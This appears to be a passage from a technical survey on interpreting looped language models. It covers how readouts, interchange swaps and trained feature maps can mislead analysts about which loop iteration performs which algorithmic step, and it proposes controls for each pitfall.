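Layer position confounds any comparison between passes. In the toy block, the number falls from 4.25 at layer 1 on pass 3 to 2.03 at layer 2 on pass 4, but the extra pass accounts for only 0.10 of this drop (from 2.13 to 2.03 at layer 2). Similarly, if a state from after R3 replaces one from after R4 and the output is wrong, the two layers may just encode the same result differently.

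*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) argues that the output head can read a looped model without the usual approximation, because every pass ends at the same place in the network as the final pass. This works well for Ouro, which is trained with a loss after every pass. Wang and Reid found that Ouro's output after the third pass matches its final output for 92% of tokens. But one layer before the end of the last pass, agreement falls to 71%. In Huginn, each pass ends at R4, where the output head alone gives nonsense and the analyst also needs the coda.

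Comparisons that use a lens to translate states into those of a later layer must also keep the distance to that layer equal. When Wang and Reid used lenses aimed at only four of Huginn's 16 passes, related concepts seemed to accumulate as the loop continued. With a lens for every pass, the number of related concepts stayed roughly level after the first few passes. The apparent growth came from the varying distance between the states and the passes the lenses were aimed at.

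### Repeated stages are not steps of an algorithm

Ordinary language models tend to process text in stages. Some layers mainly mix information between tokens, middle layers build representations that are useful for many tasks, and late layers refine the prediction of the next token. Blayney and colleagues found that looped models go through a sequence of stages on every pass. Ouro's attention profile is close to Llama's, although Ouro was looped from the start of its training. Parcae's profile matches that of a control model trained with a single pass. The converted Llama repeats only the middle stages, because the layers outside the loop handle the first and last stages. Huginn also repeats its own profile, but it is unlike that of any ordinary model Blayney and colleagues know of.

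In Ouro's later passes, the output head's accuracy falls and then recovers. The early layers apparently turn the previous pass's prediction back into a form the block can process.

These stages describe the kind of processing, not its content, so the same sequence could make one hop, make several hops or revise a whole answer. If a pass resembles a complete ordinary network, it could well contain more than one step, because ordinary networks can answer some two-hop questions in a single run. Kohli and colleagues cite work in which shallow layers find the first fact and deeper layers find the second.

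Fixed points also don't show which steps led to them, because once a state has settled, later passes look alike whatever the algorithm was. Any steps must happen before the state settles. In Huginn, they could happen over roughly the first ten passes, since probes that answer multiple-choice questions from its states keep improving for about that long.

When Ouro runs for more passes than in training, its stages change and its performance declines. This drift is not evidence of further steps either. Blayney and colleagues produced both stable and drifting stages in small Parcae-style models by varying how much of the state carries over between passes. With a factor of 0.25, the stages remain stable well beyond the training maximum of 16 passes, but with a factor of 1, they drift and predictions get worse. A step assignment measured within the training range may therefore not hold outside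 it.

### What a loss after every pass leaves uncontrolled

Ouro's outputs are readable after every pass because its training scores them. Sharma and Vu (2026), in *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, show why such a loss can leave the length of the state uncontrolled if the model normalises the state before the output head. If H is the state and ℒ the loss at that pass, then

⟨∇ℒ(H), H⟩ = 0,

which means that the loss has no direct preference for longer or shorter states. In the models they studied, the loop normalises only what each layer reads and adds the result to the original state. The length therefore carries over to the next pass and can grow.

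As the state vector grows longer, an update of the same size changes its direction less, and a normalised output head responds only to direction. Adding a vector of length 1 at right angles turns a state of length 1 by 45 degrees, but a state of length 100 by only 0.6 degrees. Sharma and Vu trained models of 129 million parameters with four passes and a loss after each pass.

| Readout in training | Final state length | Perplexity after pass 1 | Perplexity after pass 4 |
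|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised | 56,051 | 4.98 | 4.97 |
| Not normalised | 77 | 4.68 | 4.55 |
| Normalised, with a penalty on length | 22 | 4.67 | 4.53 |

The first model gives usable predictions after every pass, but they hardly improve. Comparing only its outputs or the directions of its states might suggest that it has reached a fixed point, although the state is still growing in length. Measuring distances between states can cause the opposite mistake. After the answer appears in Lam-Muir's retrained model, 96% of the squared movement is along the state's existing direction, and movement along that direction doesn't affect the output head's predictions. Reporting changes in direction and length separately would be safer.

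For the same reason, a swap between different passes can fail just because the donor's state is much longer. An analyst can rescale the donor's state to the receiver's length and repeat the swap. Rescaling should do little harm by itself, because the loss rose by less than 0.006 when Sharma and Vu reset every state to the length it had after the first pass.

Their main experiments cover models with up to 129 million parameters and no normalisation between passes. Ouro normalises between passes, so its states need not grow in this way. They also tested only length, but the argument applies to anything that affects later passes and that the readouts don't expose, which could include a count of the remaining hops.

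### Designing a causal test without known steps

None of these studies of pretrained models uses interchange to test which loop iteration performs which step. Wu, Hu and Zhang ran their swaps on versions of Ouro fine-tuned for tasks with known steps. The following design is a suggestion, not a published experiment.

The analyst needs questions with a subresult they can check separately, such as sums with brackets or "the currency of the country famous for sushi". The model should answer both the whole question and its parts correctly. Huginn correctly answers only 19% of the sums from Lu and colleagues, so most of them could not be used.

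Suppose the receiver's question is (5 − 2) + 1, with subresult 3 and answer 4. A useful first donor is (5 − 1) + 1, which has the same second step but subresult 4 and answer 5. If copying part of the donor's state into the receiver changes the output from 4 to 5, that part contains information that distinguishes the two questions. But this doesn't show whether that information is the changed digit, the subresult or the final answer.

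A donor that differs everywhere can distinguish these possibilities. For (3 + 1) + 4, the subresult is 4 and the answer is 8.

| What the copied state supplies | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that later passes use | (5 − 2) + 1 | 4 |
| The two numbers in brackets | (3 − 1) + 1 | 3 |
| The subresult | 4 + 1 | 5 |
| The last number only | (5 − 2) + 4 | 7 |
| The final answer | | 8 |

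As a control, a third donor should reach the receiver's subresult in a different way, for example with (2 + 1) + 4. If the state contains only the subresult, copying it should leave the answer at 4. The same design works for facts. If the donor asks for the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, combining that country with the receiver's question about currency should give "euro", not "yen" or "Paris".

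Pretrained models may also undo the swap. Wang and Reid found that changes to Ouro's states have to continue through all the remaining passes, because each pass tends to rebuild the original content. In Huginn, changes have an effect only within about two passes. An output of 4 could therefore mean that the model recomputed the subresult, as the A_5 network did with its products. Repeating the swap on every remaining pass guards against this, as long as it changes only the part of the state that encodes the subresult. Running Huginn for only a few passes would also help, because the output would then follow soon after the swap.

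Before running the swaps, the analyst should write down the competing assignments and what each predicts. The table lists these for a model with four passes and the donor (3 + 1) + 4. It assumes that the swap covers the position that produces the answer and that the model doesn't repair the change.

| Swap after pass | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operation per pass | 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
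| One operation every two passes | 3 or 4 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Both operations in pass 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Whole answer recalled in pass 2, no subresult | 3 or 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Where the table gives two values, the output depends on whether the answer position has already collected the numbers in brackets. Swaps at the ends of passes can't show whether pass 1 performs two operations or recalls the whole answer. To find out, the analyst has to swap between layers and look for an output of 5.

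Writing down the predictions matters more here than in the synthetic tasks because the analyst has so many readings to choose from. Huginn has four layers and 16 passes, so two decoding methods already give 128 readings at every token position, and some of them will fit almost any account of the steps. The analyst can use one set of questions to choose the layer and token position, then score all the assignments on a separate set.

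## Wrong conclusions that follow from a wrong correspondence

The errors in the table come from a mistaken idea of where a network stores a result or when the network uses it. They can occur even with accurate measurements and plenty of data.

| Error | False conclusion | How it shows | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring a shifted assignment | The network runs no step-by-step algorithm | Composed answers stay near chance, although probes find the steps in order | Compare every output with the answers for all possible hop counts |
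| Swapping the whole state | The state holds the result of step k | The donor's answer appears after a swap at any iteration | Swap only the cell for step k and leave the receiver's edges in place |
| Using a donor with the same edges | The donor had finished k hops | All step assignments get the same score | Use a donor with different edges |
| Taking a leftover result for the active one | The network has only just finished step k | A probe finds z_k, but swapping it alone changes nothing | Repeat the swap at earlier iterations |
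| Overlooking a repair | The network doesn't use the result | The receiver's own answer returns by the last pass | Read the output right after the swap, then repeat the swap on every remaining pass |
| Taking a settled state for repeated steps | The network performs the same step on every pass | Late states are nearly identical, and skipping a late pass changes nothing | Analyse the passes before the state settles |
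| Comparing different layers | The extra pass changed the result | States differ in a pattern that repeats with the block | Compare the same layer on each pass |

A shifted assignment or an overlooked repair makes an analysis miss steps that the network performs. Most of the other errors make it report steps that the network doesn't perform or place steps at the wrong iteration. The most ambiguous result is that the receiver still gives its own answer after a swap. The network may have repaired the change, the swap may have come too late, or the wrong cell may have been swapped.

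Analysts can also reach wrong conclusions by pooling inputs, trying many assignments or training a feature map. These errors are harder to see in any single result.

### Averaging over different speeds

The 11-node example again uses donor hops of size 3 and receiver hops of size 1, but now with eight hops and eight passes. If the donor has made j hops at the time of the swap, the output is 8 + 2j (mod 11). In this version, half the donors make one hop per pass and the other half make two. The table shows swaps after pass 2.

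| Speed | Donor's hops | Output | Share of pairs with this output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hop per pass | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 1.5 hops per pass (the average) | 3 | 3 | 0% |
| Two hops per pass | 4 | 5 | 50% |

Every donor follows an exact schedule, and no swap gives the output for three hops. But both fixed assignments score 50%, and donors have made three hops on average, so an analyst might wrongly report that the network walks unreliably at 1.5 hops per pass.

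Probes can also hide the mixture. Suppose that, on a 16-node cycle, a probe is always right for donors that have reached a hop and guesses for the rest. When only the fast half has reached a hop, selectivity is about 0.47, just below the threshold of 0.5 that Sesodia and colleagues use, so the onsets would show one hop per pass. If 60% of the donors were fast, selectivity would be 0.56 and the onsets would show two hops per pass.

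Sorting the donors by speed resolves this. The analyst runs each donor without a swap, uses probes to count the hops it has completed by the end of pass 2, and scores the slow and fast groups separately. The one-to-one assignment then scores 100% in the slow group and 0% in the fast group, and the assignment with two hops per pass scores the reverse. The sorting must not use the outcomes it is meant to explain, because if the analyst put each pair with whichever assignment fitted it, both groups would score 100% automatically. Where probes are unreliable, the analyst can use swaps after pass 1 to sort the donors and swaps after passes 2 and 3 to test the result.

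Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small, an ordinary 12-layer language model that they fine-tuned to add three numbers. They used distributed alignment search, a method that trains a rotation of the state so that swaps match a given algorithm. Up to layer 4, the three numbers are separate, and by layer 11 only the full sum fits. In between, each partial sum reaches only intermediate accuracy. They conclude that a layer holds different quantities for different inputs, so they combine several causal models and choose among them by input. Intermediate accuracy alone does not prove this, because a rotation that isolates a sum imperfectly would also fail on some pairs of inputs.

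A combination of causal models can leave some inputs without any intermediate variable, and it does not describe the network's internals for those inputs. Pîslar and colleagues therefore weigh interchange accuracy against the share of inputs that the structured models cover. For a looped network, an assignment that scores 90% on a third of the walks may be less informative than one that scores 85% on all of them.

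It is not known whether a single looped network mixes speeds this way. But pooling different hop counts is risky because longer walks may need a higher speed, so scoring each hop count separately is a sensible first step.

### Searching through thousands of assignments

If an analyst may choose the assignment after seeing the results, there are many to choose from. Eight steps can fit into eight iterations in 6,435 ways without changing their order. To count them, place the eight steps in a row with seven dividers that mark the boundaries between iterations. This fills 15 places, and choosing the eight that hold steps gives

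C(15, 8) = 6,435.

With 16 iterations, there are 490,314 candidates. The permutation networks have up to 200 token positions, so also choosing a position raises the 6,435 candidates to about 1.3 million.

The size of the list makes one part of the problem look worse than it is. Swaps after a given pass test only how many hops the donor has made by then, so the analyst chooses among nine values, from 0 to 8. If a network outputs random nodes on a 16-node cycle, a prediction fixed in advance is right 6% of the time. The best of the nine values is right about 15% of the time on average with 20 pairs, but only about 7% with 2,000.

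Choosing a value separately for each pair is far more likely to mislead. If the nine composed answers are all different, nine of the 16 nodes count as correct, so random outputs score 56%. An analyst who sorts inputs into many speed groups after seeing their outputs can therefore mistake noise for evidence of an algorithm.

As with the readouts of language models, the analyst should make these choices on one set of inputs and score them on another. The prompts should be divided before they are paired, so that no donor or receiver appears in both sets. Queries from the same prompt should stay in the same set because they share edges. In an earlier version of their probes, Sesodia and colleagues divided the queries at random, so the same edge list could appear in both sets. When they later probed one 4 × 8 seed again with separate prompts in each set, the hops appeared in the same iterations,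 so the overlap had done little harm for that seed.

Testing on new inputs shows that a result generalises, but not that the interpretation is right. Repeating the entire search on an untrained network of the same design shows how much of the score comes from the search itself. A low score on the untrained network is only weak evidence that the interpretation is right, because training creates many features that could raise the score even if the search hasn't found the intended step.

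Repeating a swap at the wrong iterations tests the assignment's timing. Suppose the assignment puts step 3 at iteration 4 and step 4 at iteration 5. A swap at iteration 4 should then produce the composed answer for three donor hops, but the same swap at iteration 2 or 6 should not. If all three swaps produce it, the copied state may well determine the answer, but the test doesn't support placing step 3 at iteration 4.

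The analyst should also run the search for a rival algorithm and keep pairs on which the two algorithms predict different answers. On a 16-node cycle, the natural rival to a twelve-hop forward walk is a four-hop backward walk. Over eight iterations, the forward walk has 50,388 possible assignments and the backward walk has 330, so the forward walk has about 150 times as many chances to fit by accident. The comparison is therefore fair only on prompts that neither search has used.

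### Feature maps that are too flexible

A trained feature map can be a greater risk than a long list of assignments, because the map may carry out part of the algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any invertible function, almost any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of almost any network that solves it. The theorem covers swaps whose values come from actual runs. It assumes that

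- the set of possible inputs is countable;
- different inputs produce different states at every layer;
- every layer has some state that leads to each possible output;
- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

In the walk, an assignment of one iteration per hop and an assignment of two could both reach perfect interchange accuracy in the same network if the map is powerful enough. This is roughly because different prompts produce different states, so the map can identify the prompt from the state after iteration 1 and calculate z_3 itself. After the swap, the map's inverse only needs to return some state that makes the network output the composed answer.

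The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, but Sutter and colleagues also trained maps that come close. In one task, the answer is true if two pairs of vectors are both equal or both unequal, and false otherwise. With a flexible map, a small untrained network reaches over 80% interchange accuracy on this task, though there are only two possible answers. In trained networks, linear maps work much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones. With flexible maps this difference vanishes, so accuracy no longer indicates where the network holds each result.

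The same happens in language models. When the task is to name the recipient in sentences where one of two people gives something to the other, flexible maps reach 100% interchange accuracy in models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

Those maps fail on sentences with names that were absent from their training. The test set should therefore differ from the training set in whatever a map could memorise, such as names, entities or edge lists. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps if the analyst has reason to expect a linear encoding. Otherwise the analyst has to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and the researchers know of no principled way to do so.

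### The subspace illusion and the reply

Even linear maps can lead to errors. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network of three hidden units. The network copies its input to units 1 and 3, keeps unit 2 at zero, and outputs twice unit 2 plus unit 3, so unit 1 has no effect on the output. The analyst swaps along the direction halfway between units 1 and 2, which replaces their sum with the donor's sum but keeps their difference.

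| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver, input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Donor, input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Receiver after the swap | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The output now matches the donor's, although unit 3, which normally carries the input, has not changed. The difference in unit 1 has activated unit 2, which is zero in every ordinary run.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in a feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small, on the recipient task. Swapping along it reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 47%. To check the direction, they removed the part that the layer's output weights ignore, and the reduction fell to 13.5%. Swapping all of the layer's activations slightly strengthened the preference. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check, with a reduction of 141% before the removal and 128% after. A reduction above 100%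 means that the average preference reversed.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed distributed alignment search, disagree with this interpretation. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, they say that these are facts about distributed representations, not illusions. Inputs naturally vary along directions that only partly affect later computation, so a faithful direction may also contain a part that has no effect. When they apply the check to unit 3 of the small network, the output after the swap falls from 5 to 1.8. The check therefore seems to reject unit 3 even though it carries the input.

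That figure depends on leaving the remaining part of the direction at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues describe the check as a swap along the subspace that this part spans, which requires rescaling it to length 1. By direct calculation, the units then become 1, 1.6 and 1.8, and the output is 5 again. But the misleading direction through units 1 and 2 leaves the same remaining part and gives the same result, so the check can't distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial there.

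The evidence from GPT-2 small is also open to dispute. Swapping along the direction in the feed-forward layer changes the preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that moving a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the model's preference without changing its answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so three effects of this size could together change the answer. In a further experiment on recalled facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that a map needs many training examples and separate test examples, which seems right whether or not one accepts the term "illusion".

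Matching a loop iteration to an algorithm step is a claim about what the network does in ordinary runs. A swap that works only because it gives a unit a value it never has in ordinary runs is poor evidence of when the network computed a result. Comparing the swapped states with ordinary ones would reveal some of these cases.

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe maps that connect two directions the network itself does not connect, though both are active in ordinary runs. One direction distinguishes the inputs and the other steers the output. For instance, a map could link the gender of a sentence's subject to the direction that makes a verb plural, so that a swap from "man" to "woman" changes "is" to "are". They report that distributed alignment search finds such features on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition when it uses linear maps slightly more flexible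 than rotations.

In a looped network, a map could link a leftover result, z_3, to the directions for the current node, z_5, after iteration 5. Swapping z_3 may then seem to work, and the analyst would place step 3 two iterations too late. The map would also have to supply the two hops from z_3 to z_5. It can learn them if every prompt has the same edges, but not if the edges are new and the copied position doesn't contain them. This is a good reason to test on tasks with new edges in every prompt.

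### One feature map for all iterations

Using the same feature map at every iteration leaves the analyst much less freedom in fitting it. A rotation of 256 coordinates has 32,640 adjustable angles, so eight separate rotations, one per iteration, have 261,120. The analyst can also train a shared map on swaps at some iterations and test it on swaps at others, always at the same layer of the block.

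Suppose that a network makes one hop every two passes, but the analyst assumes one hop per pass. Separate maps for each pass would hide this mistake only if they added one hop after passes 1 and 2, two after passes 3 and 4, and so on up to four after passes 7 and 8. A shared map can't do this unless the pass number can be recovered from the state. An iteration embedding may make that possible, so networks without one are better subjects. Sesodia and colleagues found every hop in order in the three seeds that solved the task without an iteration embedding.

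A map shared across iterations doesn't rule out a constant delay. If the network is always one hop behind the assignment, a map that adds one hop fits at every iteration. Fresh edges also help rule out this delay, because the map can't add a hop along an edge it has no access to.

Requiring identical maps can also be too strict. An iteration embedding may shift all states by a different constant at each pass, and the norm of the states may grow during the loop. Letting the map subtract a constant and rescale the state at each pass corrects for both and adds few parameters. The first passes may still be collecting the start node from the prompt, and the last passes may be converting the answer into digits, so it is reasonable to require a shared map only for the passes in between. If each hop takes two passes, the analyst should compare only every second pass.

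A network can encode nodes differently on different iterations and still match the assigned steps. If a map shared across iterations fails, but separate maps for each iteration work on new prompts and pass the controls, the step assignment may still be correct.
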